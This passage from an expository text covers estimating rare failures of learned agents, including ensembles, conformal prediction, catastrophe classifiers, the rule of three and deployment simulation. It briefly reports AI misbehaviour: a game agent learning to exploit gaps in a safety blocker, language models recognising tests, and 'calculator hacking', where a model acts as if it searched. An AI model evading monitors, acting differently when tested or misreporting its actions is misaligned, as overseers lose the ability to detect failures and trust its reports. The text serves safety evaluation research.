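The average on the right is the aleatoric part, and the disagreement between models is the epistemic part. If half of the models assign a crash a probability of 100% and the other half assign it 0%, the total uncertainty is 1 bit, all of it epistemic. If every model assigns a crash a probability of 50%, the total is also 1 bit, but all of it is aleatoric.

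The hidden ambulance doesn't fit neatly into either category. Every model trained in a simulator without ambulances will wrongly predict, with near certainty, that driving on beside a large white vehicle is safe. Because the models agree and each one is confident, both parts of the uncertainty are close to zero.

Now suppose the training data come from real roads, where one large white vehicle in 1,000 is an ambulance. Every good model will then predict a 0.1% chance of a mistake. Given the car's current inputs, the mistake is a matter of chance, because nothing in them identifies the ambulance, but an engineer could supply the missing information by adding a siren detector. *Nothing to Disagree About* (Khan and Šiljak, 2026) makes the general point that whether uncertainty counts as chance or missing information depends on what reaches the model, because anything it can't read from its inputs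 behaves like irreducible noise.

Entropy measures how hard an outcome is to predict, not how bad it would be. The entropy of a 0.1% chance is only about 0.011 bits, so an alarm triggered by high entropy would not go off, even though this state is exactly at the threshold for asking under the penalties used earlier.

### Blind spots and outliers

Ramakrishnan and colleagues distinguish blind spots from outliers. An outlier is a rare individual case that lies far from the rest of the data, whereas a blind spot is a systematic region of the agent's representation where training and reality don't match. Ambulances are rare, for example, but the car represents an encounter with one as a large white vehicle alongside, which is a common state. Detecting an outlier requires features that set it apart, and the agent lacks those features in a blind spot.

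An outlier isn't necessarily a blind spot either. A carnival float may look unlike anything in the training data, yet driving past it may be correct. A detector that flags unusual sights could therefore stop the car unnecessarily for the float but let the car drive on beside the ambulance.

The two can overlap. If the ambulance is at a crash scene with flares and smoke, the scene as a whole may be unusual, and an outlier detector might help even if the car can't recognise an ambulance.

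### Disagreement among models

An ensemble is a group of models that learn the same task from different random starting points, often with the data in a different order. The models make similar predictions where data are plentiful but tend to differ where data are scarce, so a wide spread of predictions is a warning that they have seen few similar cases. For example, their predictions might diverge when a humanoid agent starts in a pose unlike any it practised.

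It can't flag a mistake that all its members share. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026), a study of AI systems that judge other systems' answers, gives a formula that applies more widely. Suppose that J models make errors with variance σ², and that ρ is the correlation between the errors of any two models. According to *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026), the expected disagreement is

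σ² × (1 − ρ) × (J − 1)/J.

If J models each have an expected squared error of σ² and their errors have correlation ρ, the expected squared error of their average is σ² × (1 + (J − 1)ρ)/J. This error and the models' expected disagreement add up to σ². With five models and uncorrelated errors, the disagreement is 0.8σ² and the average's squared error is 0.2σ². With a correlation of 0.9, the disagreement drops to 0.08σ² and the error rises to 0.92σ². For a given σ², the models therefore disagree least when their average is least accurate. Models trained in the same simulator all make the same mistake about the ambulance, so ρ is close to 1.

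More training data can make epistemic uncertainty less useful for detecting unfamiliar inputs. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on pictures of aeroplanes, dogs and trucks. As the training set grew, its estimated epistemic uncertainty shrank and became less useful for spotting pictures of anything else. The extra data had reduced uncertainty about how to tell the three classes apart, which has little to do with whether a new picture shows one of them.

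Khan and Šiljak tested disagreement among three models on a simulated robot that pushes a T-shaped block. Each model predicted the next camera image in a compressed form, and Khan and Šiljak converted each prediction into a position to compare it with the true one. They also changed the simulated world partway through a run. The table gives the error and the disagreement relative to the same run without the change.

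| Change | Error in predicted position | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Slippery floor | × 2.79 | × 0.77 |
| Higher friction | × 1.45 | × 1.07 |
| Sudden shove to the block | × 11.2 | × 1.00 |

On the slippery floor, the models were much less accurate but agreed with each other more. An alarm with a 5% false-alarm rate on normal runs went off in only 2% of the slippery ones, so sounding alarms at random in 5% of runs would have caught more of them. Changing the lighting, which didn't affect how anything moved, raised disagreement more than any change in friction did.

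Khan and Šiljak traced the problem to the models' inputs. The models received the speed of the robot's pusher as a number but had to infer the block's movement from images, and they did not account for how the block responded to a push. None of them represented the change in the floor, so it did not make their predictions diverge. The ensemble had only three members, trained for about 5% as many steps as the original model, so the exact figures may not carry over. But Khan and Šiljak found that the original, fully trained model also failed to account for the block's response, which makes their explanation fairly convincing.

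Disagreement still ranked one-step prediction errors reasonably well on familiar runs, with a correlation of 0.56, but it was little better than chance over long imagined sequences. Another measure, the gap between the predicted and the actual next image, did roughly double on the slippery floor. However, this gap can only be measured after the robot has acted. It might not help with the ambulance, since the next image may look just as the car predicted.

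Training several copies of a large robot policy is expensive, so some methods estimate the spread from a single copy. Saavedra-Ruiz, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Coherent Moment Propagation*, found a serious flaw in one such method, BayesDiff. These policies build each action in T small steps, and uncertainty about the model's weights shifts each step by an amount of order 1/T. BayesDiff treats the shifts as independent, so their variances add up to order T × 1/T² = 1/T, which approaches zero as the number of steps grows. But the same weights produce every step, so the shifts can all go the same way and add up to order T × 1/T = 1, however many steps there are.

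In a small test problem with 100 steps, BayesDiff's estimate of the variance was 1/46 of the true value, and it halved each time the number of steps doubled. So a developer could make a robot look more certain just by making its calculations more precise. The replacement that Saavedra-Ruiz and colleagues propose tracks the link between steps, and its estimate came within 1% of the true value. But even a perfect estimate of the variance can only reveal what copies of the model would disagree about.

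### Distance from the training data

Another approach is to measure how far a new situation is from anything in training. A common choice is the Mahalanobis distance,

d² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ),

where x is the list of the new situation's features, μ is their average in the training data and Σ is their covariance. Dividing by the covariance means that a feature that varied a lot in training counts for less. If d is above some threshold, the agent treats the situation as unfamiliar.

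This can flag a snowstorm or a road full of smoke, but it misses anything whose distinguishing features the model never learned. Li and colleagues trained a network to tell aeroplanes, cats and trucks apart, then used the Mahalanobis distance to detect pictures of dogs, with an AUC of 0.537, barely better than guessing. The network had learned features that separate cats from trucks, and those features put dogs in the same place as cats. An ambulance ends up in the same place as a white van for the same reason. Bigger networks with more varied training learn more features, but in these tests even one trained on internet-scale data couldn't separate all the unfamiliar pictures from the familiar ones.

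A network's uncertainty about its answer is no better a guide. When Li and colleagues set thresholds on uncertainty that let through 95% of familiar pictures, more than 60% of unfamiliar ones also got through on average.

One could instead train the network with an extra category for "anything else". In the researchers' tests, this worked only for objects that resembled the training examples in that category. They consider it unrealistic for tasks such as driving, where the surprises differ each time.

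### The worst part of the distribution

An agent's return is the total reward it collects in an episode. Most agents learn only the average return of each action. Distributional reinforcement learning estimates how likely each possible return is, so the agent can choose the action whose worst outcomes are least bad. A common measure of those outcomes is the average of the worst 5% of returns, a form of conditional value at risk.

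Suppose an action earns +1 in 99 cases out of 100 and −1,000 in the other one. The mean is

(99 × 1 − 1,000) / 100 ≈ −9,

while the worst five cases are the disaster and four of the ordinary outcomes, with an average of

(4 × 1 − 1,000) / 5 ≈ −199.

Suppose an agent can either take the risk or stop and ask for help, which carries a guaranteed penalty of 20. An agent that judges the risk by its mean outcome will take it, while one that judges it by the worst 5% of outcomes will ask for help.

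Unlike disagreement and distance, this method is designed to capture randomness in outcomes, so in principle it can deal with a blind spot. The car can learn that driving on beside a large white vehicle occasionally ends very badly, even if it can't tell ambulances from vans. But the training data must include such outcomes, and a simulator without ambulances never produces them.

Even when the disaster is possible in training, the agent may not encounter it. Fifty independent samples miss a 1% outcome with probability 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60%. The estimated mean and the estimated average of the worst 5% are then both +1, so the action looks safe. If the disaster occurs once, the estimated average of the worst 5% is about −399, and if it occurs more often, the estimate is even lower. No set of 50 samples therefore gives an estimate close to the true value of about −199.

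A program can also miss the disaster because of how it stores the distribution. If it keeps only ten evenly spaced percentiles, from the 5th to the 95th, all ten will be +1 no matter how many samples it has, because the disaster lies entirely below the 5th.

Averaging over the worst 5% gives a rare loss at most 20 times the weight it has in the mean. If the −1,000 came up once in a million cases, the average of the worst 5% would be 0.98, almost the same as if it never happened. An agent could average over, say, the worst 0.1% instead, but only one sample in 1,000 falls there, so it would need far more data.

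### Sets of answers with a guaranteed error rate

Conformal prediction uses any score of how badly an answer fits a case to build a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability, 1 − α.

1. Collect n calibration cases with known answers, and compute the score of the right answer in each.
2. Sort the scores from lowest to highest, and take as the threshold the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
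3. In a new case, keep every answer whose score is no higher than the threshold.

With 99 calibration cases and α = 0.05, the threshold is the 95th-lowest score. If the new case comes from the same source as the others, the score of its right answer is equally likely to have any rank among the 100, so it exceeds the threshold at most 5% of the time. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) notes that this holds for any choice of score and without knowing how the data arise. But the calibration cases and the new case must be independent draws from one distribution. Calibrating a car on streets without ambulances and then using it on streets with them breaks that condition.

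The guarantee is also an average over all cases. If one large white vehicle in 1,000 is an ambulance, the method could be wrong about every ambulance and add only 0.1 percentage points to its error rate, out of the 5 allowed. A smaller α would help, but the threshold must be one of the calibration scores, so guaranteeing at most one error in 1,000 requires at least 999 calibration cases. With fewer, the prediction set must include every possible answer to meet the guarantee.

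*SafeCommit* (Akewar and Ranjan, 2026) applies the idea to an agent that acts on its memory of past work. The agent doesn't use reinforcement learning, but it faces a similar problem. Suppose the agent remembers that a folder holds temporary files, but someone has since begun to keep shared results there. The method lists several versions of the situation that fit the evidence and uses conformal prediction to discard the implausible ones. The agent acts only if the action is safe in every remaining version. Otherwise it makes a harmless check, such as looking up who owns the folder, or gives up.

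Akewar and Ranjan tested this in a simulation with three to six possible situations per episode and a target of at most 5% unsafe actions. They define the unsafe rate as the share of all episodes that end in an unsafe action, so an agent could lower it by refusing to act. When the agent could not check, it often refused to act, and it had an unsafe rate of 2.5% but completed only 44.7% of its tasks. With up to two checks, it acted in every episode, completed 97.4% of its tasks and had an unsafe rate of 2.6%. An agent that always acted on the most plausible situation had an unsafe rate of 41.2%.

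In those runs, the list always included the true situation. When the researchers left it out in about a tenth of the episodes, the unsafe rate rose to 10.1%, twice the target. If the list omits the true situation with probability β, the guarantee weakens from α to α + β. Here that limit is 15.1%, so the observed rate is consistent with the mathematics.

The agent still did not give up in any episode. With the truth missing, the remaining possibilities could all support the same wrong action, and no check could restore the truth. Judging from the figures, about three in four omissions ended in an unsafe action. Akewar and Ranjan call the simulation a proof of concept, and real agents may omit the truth more or less often. But a car whose list of possibilities does not include an ambulance has the same problem, which better calibration would not fix.

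### Predictors that learn from catastrophes

A more direct approach is to train a program on past catastrophes to predict new ones. Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016) did this in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* because agents repeatedly learned to avoid the same mistakes and then made them again. As an agent improves, catastrophes disappear from its recent experience, and its network gradually loses what it learned about them.

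Lipton and colleagues' remedy was a second network, the fear model, which estimates the probability of a catastrophe within the next few steps. After each catastrophe, the program permanently stores the states that led up to it in a danger list. The fear model trains on equal numbers of dangerous and safe states, and the agent loses λF of reward for entering a state, where F is the model's output and λ sets the size of the penalty. They prove that if rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the best policy spends at most a fraction ε of its time in danger states, the penalty lowers the agent's average reward by at most λε. In simple test problems, agents with the fear model learned to avoid catastrophes indefinitely. But the model learns only from catastrophes that have already happened, and someone has to specify which states count as catastrophic.

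In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) tried to prevent even the first catastrophe. A person watched an agent play a video game for about four and a half hours and blocked every catastrophic action. A classifier called the Blocker learned to imitate these decisions and then took over. No catastrophes occurred in Pong and Space Invaders, where the researchers had chosen simple ones to prevent. In Road Runner, where the catastrophe was losing a life on the first level, the rate dropped from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame.

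An early version of the Blocker in Road Runner shows how such a predictor can fail. The agent could score more by dying at the right moment and replaying the easy first level. The Blocker prevented this until, after 16 million frames, the agent learned to wait in the top right corner and die there. This position looked different from the rest, and the Blocker did not block it. The agent was in effect searching for the Blocker's mistakes, so a predictor that works on ordinary play may not work on an agent that is rewarded for exploiting its mistakes. Correcting errors in the human labels and retraining cut the death rate by a factor of 20.

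Saunders and colleagues also estimated how much human time the method takes:

time = time per observation × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed.

In Pong, a beginner agent attempted a catastrophe once in 166 observations. At 0.8 seconds per observation, collecting 120 examples took about 4.4 hours. A skilled agent attempted one about once in 100,000 observations, so collecting the same number would have taken 110 days. The safer an agent already is, the longer it takes to learn what its remaining failures look like.

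*Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) trains a critic to overestimate the probability that an action will lead to failure. Training raises the critic's estimates for actions the current policy would choose and lowers them for actions already in the data, so actions the agent has seldom tried look riskier than they may be. Before acting, the agent samples up to 100 candidate actions, looking for one whose estimated risk is low enough. On five simulated robot tasks, this reduced failures during training by up to 50% compared with earlier methods. The agent still has to fail a few times to learn. The critic also wouldn't overestimate the risk in the ambulance case, because driving on beside a large white vehicle is one of the most common actions in the data.

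### Failure alarms for robots

Recent work combines these ideas in alarms that monitor a robot while it works. Most of these robots learn by imitating people rather than by reinforcement learning, but the alarm's task is much the same in both cases.

*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras et al., 2025) combines two warning signs. The first is an unfamiliar scene, detected by training one network to copy the outputs of another, which has random weights, on scenes from successful runs. The copy is poor in unfamiliar scenes. The second is uncertainty about which action to take, measured by how scattered a batch of the policy's possible actions is. The alarm goes off only if both signs stay high over a short period, so a strange scene that the robot can handle shouldn't trigger it.

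On five tasks, two of them with physical robots, this caught 91% of failures but also raised a false alarm in 35% of successful runs. Raising the alarm when either sign appeared caught practically every failure, but gave false alarms in 95% of successful runs. A stricter way of setting the thresholds cut false alarms to 16% but caught only 72% of failures.

Conformal prediction sets the thresholds from successful runs and guarantees a limit on false alarms in familiar conditions. It can't guarantee a limit on missed failures, because that would require examples of failure. Römer and colleagues acknowledge this, and the version that caught 91% uses a simpler threshold that lacks even the false-alarm guarantee. Thresholds without a strict guarantee are common in the field. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026) also calibrates on normal runs, and treats its error level as approximate because it skips the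 small-sample correction.

The limit on false alarms also depends on conditions staying the same. *SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) found that an alarm that reads a robot policy's internal activity was unreliable when the table was cluttered or the instructions were reworded. After the team added runs with such changes to the training and calibration data, the alarm's F1 on a physical robot rose from 0.41 to 0.54 with one policy and from 0.75 to 0.81 with another.

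An alarm that always predicted failure would have scored 0.73 and 0.77 on the same tests, so even the improved alarm did worse with the first policy. This comparison is a little harsh on the improved alarm, because its scores are averages over a wide range of thresholds, some of them poor. More important for rare failures, failures were common in these tests. Always predicting failure gives an F1 of 0.73 only if about 58% of the runs failed.

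This evidence comes from robots that fail often, in conditions chosen to make them fail. If the alarm of Römer and colleagues kept its 91% detection rate and 35% false alarm rate on a robot that failed once in 1,000 runs, only about one alarm in 385 would be real. That would be too many interruptions for a human supervisor, but a tester might still find the scores useful for choosing which simulated situations to run.

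## What a long run of tests without failure shows

Before releasing an agent, developers usually want a record of test episodes without failures. The strength of this evidence depends on the number of episodes relative to how rare the failure is.

### Right on average, usually too low

An agent with failure rate p fails np times on average in n episodes, so the estimate k/n (failures divided by episodes) averages p. The estimate is therefore unbiased, and counting failures does not underrate risk on average.

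A typical test campaign is another matter. The humanoid agent of Uesato and colleagues fell about once in 110,000 episodes. Suppose many testers each run it for 10,000 episodes. The chance that a given tester sees no fall is

(1 − 1/110,000)^10,000 ≈ 0.913.

91% of the testers report a failure rate of zero. The others see at least one fall and report a rate of at least one in 10,000, which is 11 times the true rate. No tester can report a rate close to the true one, because 10,000 episodes allow no value between zero and one in 10,000. The average across testers is correct only because a few large overestimates offset many zeros, and a company normally runs only one campaign.

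The imbalance fades as failures accumulate:

| Episodes | Expected falls | Estimate too low | Exactly right | Too high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.09 | 91.3% | 0% | 8.7% |
| 110,000 | 1 | 36.8% | 36.8% | 26.4% |
| 1,100,000 | 10 | 45.8% | 12.5% | 41.7% |

If p is the chance of failure per episode, a test is more likely than not to find no failures until it reaches about 0.69/p episodes, or 76,000 for this agent. Uesato and colleagues overstate the problem at one point by saying that the chance of seeing no failure after 2/p episodes is more than 50%. The correct figure is e⁻², or 13.5%.

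Random testing needed 11,000 episodes in a driving simulator and 510,000 with a humanoid to estimate the true failure rate within a factor of three 95% of the time. Observing a single fall by the humanoid took 77 hours on average.

General theorems about averages don't rescue the tester. Hoeffding's inequality guarantees that an average is within ε of the truth with probability 1 − δ once

n ≥ a² ln(1/δ) / (2ε²),

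where a is the range of possible outcomes. For the hypothetical car company, an accident does 100 million times as much harm as a mile does good. That multiplies a by 10⁸ and the required number of miles by 10¹⁶. This is too pessimistic, because the inequality takes no account of how rare accidents are. At the company's break-even rate of 10⁻⁸ per mile, the variance of the harm is about 10⁸, so 100 million miles would bring the typical error down to the benefit of one mile. That is still a very long test drive.

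### The rule of three

A tester who has seen no failures can report an upper limit instead of zero. The usual choice is the failure rate at which a clean run would have had only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05
n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3
p ≈ 3/n

The last step uses the approximation ln(1 − p) ≈ −p for small p. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) credits the result, known as the "rule of three", to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

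After 300,000 episodes without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is one in 100,000. The humanoid agent's true rate is just below that, and it would have a 6.5% chance of completing such a test without a fall. Testers would need about 330,000 episodes to have a 95% chance of seeing a fall, which is more episodes than the agent's entire training used.

One failure raises the upper limit on the failure rate from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so one failure in 500,000 episodes is slightly better evidence of safety than none in 300,000. The car company would have to drive about 300 million miles without an at-fault accident to show that its rate is below the 10⁻⁸ per mile it needs.

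### What the rule takes for granted

The rule holds only if the episodes are independent, the test conditions match those of real use, and the agent stays the same.

Suppose the 300,000 episodes consisted of 3,000 starting poses repeated 100 times each, and the pose alone decided whether the agent fell. The tester would have run only 3,000 independent tests, and the limit would be one in 1,000. When similar tests are only partly correlated, Kaur divides the number of tests by the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the size of each group of similar tests and ρ is the correlation within a group. For example, AdvBench contains 520 harmful requests for testing chatbots. If a model refuses them all, the rule gives a limit of about 0.57%. If the requests came in groups of 25 with a correlation of 0.1, they would count as only about 153 independent requests, and the limit would be roughly 2%.

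A measured failure rate also depends on what counts as one test. Kaur cites Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reports harmful responses to 4 of 328 prompts. Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, so a reader can't work out the failure rate per response, which is the rate users would experience.

A mismatch between test and use is worse, because running more of the same tests doesn't fix it. A car could complete a billion clean episodes in a simulator that has no ambulances and still be dangerous near a real one. If a share g of real episodes involves something absent from the tests, all of those episodes might fail, so the upper limit on the failure rate becomes roughly 3/n + g. With 300,000 clean episodes and g = 1/1,000, the limit is about one in 990, and nearly all of it comes from the situations that were never tested.

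Kaur compared two popular benchmarks with 9,089 real queries to chatbots and found the benchmark prompts about three times as similar to each other as to the queries. This shows the benchmarks don't represent ordinary use, though they might still resemble the real attacks they are meant to imitate.

A language model may also recognise a test and behave differently. In the OpenAI study *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) had a model sort transcripts into tests and real use. It correctly labelled at least 98.9% of the transcripts from every group of traditional tests, and mislabelled only 5.4% of real conversations as tests.

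Every update changes the agent, so the assumption that it stays the same no longer holds. A new version can be less reliable than the one with the clean record, as the humanoid agent showed.

Finally, someone has to notice the failures. If a grader catches only half of them, the limit doubles to 6/n.

### Adding what was known before the tests

The probability that the failure rate is below 3/n depends on how plausible a low rate was before testing, as well as on the test results, so the rule of three alone doesn't show that this probability is 95%. Bayesian methods express that initial plausibility as a prior, a probability distribution over the possible rates.

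With a uniform prior, the expected failure rate after n clean tests is 1/(n + 2), the same Laplace smoothing applied to labels earlier, and there is a 95% probability that the rate is below about 3/n. Williams and colleagues instead use the Jeffreys prior, which gives more weight to extreme rates. With k failures in n tests, the expected rate is then (k + ½)/(n + 1), and the 95% limit after a clean run is about 1.9/n. For the same 300,000 clean episodes, the expected rate is about one in 300,000 with the uniform prior and one in 600,000 with the Jeffreys prior.

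Neither prior is neutral. The uniform prior assigns 99.9% probability to a failure rate above 1 in 1,000 episodes, which is absurd for a well-trained agent but perhaps reasonable for an untested one.

Conservative Bayesian inference asks for less. The assessor states a single belief, such as 90% confidence that the failure rate is at most ε = one in a million, and the calculation uses the least favourable prior consistent with it. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues worked on conservative claims of this sort for critical software in 2011. In this example, the worst prior puts 90% of the probability at exactly ε and the remaining 10% at some higher rate q. After n clean tests, the expected failure rate is

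[0.9 ε(1 − ε)ⁿ + 0.1 q(1 − q)ⁿ] / [0.9(1 − ε)ⁿ + 0.1(1 − q)ⁿ],

with q chosen to make the result as large as possible.

Before any tests, the worst q is 1, meaning an agent that always fails, and the expected failure rate is about 0.1. The expected rate falls to about 4.9 in a million after 10,000 tests without a failure, and to about 1.1 in a million after 300,000. At that point the worst q is about one in 224,000, which is high enough to matter but low enough that an agent with that failure rate would have had a fair chance of passing every test.

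Clean tests are therefore strong evidence that the agent is not terrible. But this worst case never drops below one in a million, however many clean tests follow. That figure came from the assessor's other evidence, so the conclusion is poor if that evidence is poor.

### Targets beyond the reach of testing

Engineers of critical systems faced this problem long before it arose for learned agents. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) gives 10⁻⁹ failures per hour as an example of a target for such systems. By the rule of three, demonstrating that rate would take three billion hours without failure. That is about 340,000 years for one machine, or 34 years for 10,000 machines running continuously with unchanged software.

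Butler and Finelli (1993) and Littlewood and Strigini (1993) concluded that testing alone can't establish such extreme reliability. For example, under the uniform prior, the probability of passing m more tests after n clean ones is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1), which is about one half when m equals n. A clean year therefore gives only about even odds of a second clean year, unless there is some other reason to trust the system.

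Aircraft engineers have reasons besides test results to trust their software. They analyse the hazards, write down what the system must never do and check the software against that. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, no modern aircraft has crashed because this check failed. Accidents trace back to mistakes in deciding what the system should do.

This depends on understanding how the software works, which is currently hard for a system that learned its behaviour. Its developers must instead rely on random testing and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke failures). Bloomfield and Rushby write that these methods "deliver very low confidence" and suggest surrounding the learned part with simpler guards that engineers can verify.

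Their comparison with a civil nuclear reactor illustrates an argument from design. If the core doesn't contain enough fissile material for a nuclear explosion, we can rule one out without relying on the reactor's operating record.

### When a clean benchmark is strong evidence

For failures that are fairly common, a clean result can be very informative. Kaur compares two hypotheses about a model: a high failure rate p, and an acceptable rate of half that. A run of n clean tests multiplies the odds in favour of the high rate by

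Λ = [(1 − p)/(1 − p/2)]ⁿ.

A value near 1 means that the tests have hardly changed anything.

| High failure rate | Λ after 520 clean tests | Clean tests needed for Λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.07 | 458 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.77 | 4,602 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.97 | 46,049 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.997 | 460,514 |

The same 520 prompts therefore give good evidence about one kind of harm and almost none about another. If a developer can run at most N independent tests, a clean result can halve the odds only if p is above about 1.4/N. With 100,000 tests, that is 1.4 in 100,000. Kaur argues that below this threshold, developers should stop asking for bigger benchmarks and look for a different kind of evidence.

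How small Λ has to be depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. If releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as a needless delay, and the odds that the model is unsafe start out even, the tests must reduce those odds to one in 100. This takes 915 clean tests when the high rate is one in 100, and 92,097 when it is one in 10,000.

Kaur also argues that a clean result can be stronger evidence than a single failure, which happens with 520 tests when p is above about 0.13%. This is less striking than it sounds, because at p = 1% a tester should see about five failures, so seeing just one is itself evidence for the lower rate. Kaur's formulas imply that a single failure is evidence of danger, but weaker evidence than a clean result, only when p is between about 0.13% and 0.27%.

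Reproducing a harmful output in testing nearly settles whether a model can produce it, but a test run without failures is almost no evidence that the model can't produce a rare one. The definition of a blind spot has the same asymmetry.

Improving a test can provide more evidence of safety than running more tests. In a hypothetical example, a team of attackers succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. One failed attempt is then as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 clean prompts at a failure rate of one in 1,000. If the team also succeeds against 85% of safe models, even five failed attempts are weaker evidence than that, so a high success rate for attacks doesn't by itself make a test informative.

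### A learner averages in the same way

An agent that learns average returns can go wrong just as a tester can.

Suppose an action earns +1 except for a 1-in-1,000 chance of −10,000. Its mean is

(999 × 1 − 10,000) / 1,000 ≈ −9,

so an agent that could instead do nothing, for a reward of 0, should never take it. But the chance of 100 tries without a disaster is 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90%. Nine agents in ten would then have an average of exactly +1 and every reason to continue. An agent that had met one disaster would have an average of about −99, 11 times worse than the truth.

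Lipton and colleagues found that even an agent that has experienced the disaster can forget it. If the agent moves its estimate of an action's value a tenth of the way towards each new reward, a disaster takes the estimate from +1 to about −999. But after 66 harmless tries, which might come from occasional exploration, the estimate is positive again, and the agent starts taking the action again.

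Uesato and colleagues suggest that perhaps 99% of the reinforcement learning literature depends on random sampling of this kind, and they expect such methods not to provide the guarantees that highly reliable systems need. Training their driving agents on tracks with sharper turns than the test tracks made the agents roughly 20 times less likely to crash, presumably because they then crashed often enough in training to learn from it.

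### Choosing between spotless records

Developers often have several versions of an agent and want to release the safest. Uesato and colleagues tried to choose among their 50 versions of the humanoid agent by random testing. After 500,000 episodes, 36 of them had never failed, so they could only have picked one of those 36 at random. Yet in the longer runs of 160,000 episodes each, all but two of the 50 failed at least once, including at least 34 of the 36 that had not failed in the random testing.

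Comparing two agents' failure rates requires observing failures. Kaur calculates that detecting a drop in failure rate from 1% to 0.5% with 80% probability takes about 3,700 tests of each model. At the humanoid's failure rate, detecting a halving would take about four million episodes for each agent.

Williams and colleagues report that four successive models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, all had an unsafe rate of 0.0% on the extremism prompts in OpenAI's benchmark of difficult prompts. In actual use, their rates were 0.1, 2.0, 0.8 and 4.6 per 100,000 replies. These rates are low, and chance may explain some of the variation, but the benchmark could not have revealed any of it.

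The rule of three is also less reliable when an agent is selected for its clean record. Suppose 50 agents all have a true failure rate of exactly 3/n, and each goes through n tests. Each has a 5% chance of a clean record, but the chance that at least one of them gets one is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or 92%. A developer who tests all 50 and presents the best record should therefore use a limit of about 6.9/n instead of 3/n. Alternatively, the developer can pick one agent and test it again from scratch.

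Retraining an agent on its known failures can teach it to handle those cases without making it safe in general. Uesato and colleagues tested agents on the starting conditions that had made them fail during training. This often found failures quickly, and for the median humanoid agent it took about 10,000 episodes instead of 110,000. But one humanoid agent passed every one of these tests and still fell from other poses. Someone who looked only at those tests would have concluded that the problem was solved.

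### From a test to a fleet

Over N episodes of real use, the expected number of failures is Np, and the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. At the humanoid's rate, a million episodes contain about nine falls on average and almost certainly at least one.

After n tests without failure, the rule of three allows for up to 3N/n failures in N uses. A service that handles 1,000 times as many episodes as its developers tested could have 3,000 failures without contradicting its clean record. A taxi company that completed 300,000 test rides without failure and now provides 500,000 rides a week could have five failures every week. These are upper limits, and the true number might be zero, but the tests don't justify assuming so.

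Copies of the same agent also tend to make the same mistakes. If one car in a fleet misreads a road closure, the next car to arrive will probably misread it too. This doesn't change the expected number of failures, but it makes it more likely that several happen at once.

### Forecasting failures from real conversations

Wide use also leaves a record of the situations that arise, which OpenAI's deployment simulation uses. Williams and colleagues take conversations from an earlier model, with identifying details removed, and cut each one off after a message from the user. The new model writes the next reply, and another model checks that reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The share of bad replies is the forecast of how often the new model will misbehave in use. This method still relies on counting failures, but in conditions much closer to real use than a benchmark's.

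The team analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases of GPT-5 models. Across 60 forecasts for three of those releases, the predicted rate was generally within a factor of two to five of the actual rate. In 13 cases, the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 and the simulation could be compared with the difficult prompts. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of these cases, and the prompts did so in seven.

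For GPT-5.4, the simulation was only about as accurate overall as assuming that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model, partly because many of the rates hardly changed. The simulation was more accurate mainly where there was a real change.

The largest error for GPT-5.4 was an underestimate of "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, or 21 times higher. Williams and colleagues traced most of this error to differences between the simulated and the real environment. With a perfect copy of the environment, their largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. A larger sample would not have fixed this mismatch.

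Conditions also change over time. The typical misbehaviour rate varied more during a single release than from one release to the next, although changes to the models' instructions may explain part of this.

The team was appropriately cautious about types of misbehaviour that nobody had seen before. The rule of three would give an upper limit of 0.0004% for about 700,000 conversations, but the team claimed only to rule out new types more frequent than about 0.003%. They assumed that their audit might miss any type with fewer than ten examples and allowed for up to ten new types at once, which in effect meant requiring 20 expected cases instead of three.

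Even a long run of tests will probably miss the rarest failures. Williams and colleagues point out that a catastrophe that happens once in ten million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of one million (the chance is about 10%). Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) note the same limitation in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* and propose a faster estimator, one of several that deliberately search for severe behaviour.

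### Waymo's record and the closed freeway

Counting failures is a very good way to estimate their rate when there are many of them. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. They had 0.67 crashes with injuries per million miles, compared with an estimated 3.77 for human drivers on similar roads. Over that distance, this means about 180 crashes instead of more than 1,000, a reduction of 82%. Because there were so many crashes, chance alone would move Waymo's figure by only about 15% either way.

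For crashes with serious injuries, the reduction was 95%, or about three crashes where human drivers would have had 58. Because three is a small number, the true rate could plausibly be nearly three times the observed rate, but that would still be less than a sixth of the human rate.

Three of the five areas had no serious crashes, but this is stronger evidence of safety in some areas than in others. In Los Angeles, human drivers would have had about ten over the same distance, so having none is very unlikely to be luck. Around Atlanta, where Waymo had driven only 8.6 million miles, human drivers would have had about two, and a fleet only as safe as them would have had none 15% of the time. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.35 serious crashes per million miles for Atlanta, which is higher than the human rate of 0.22.

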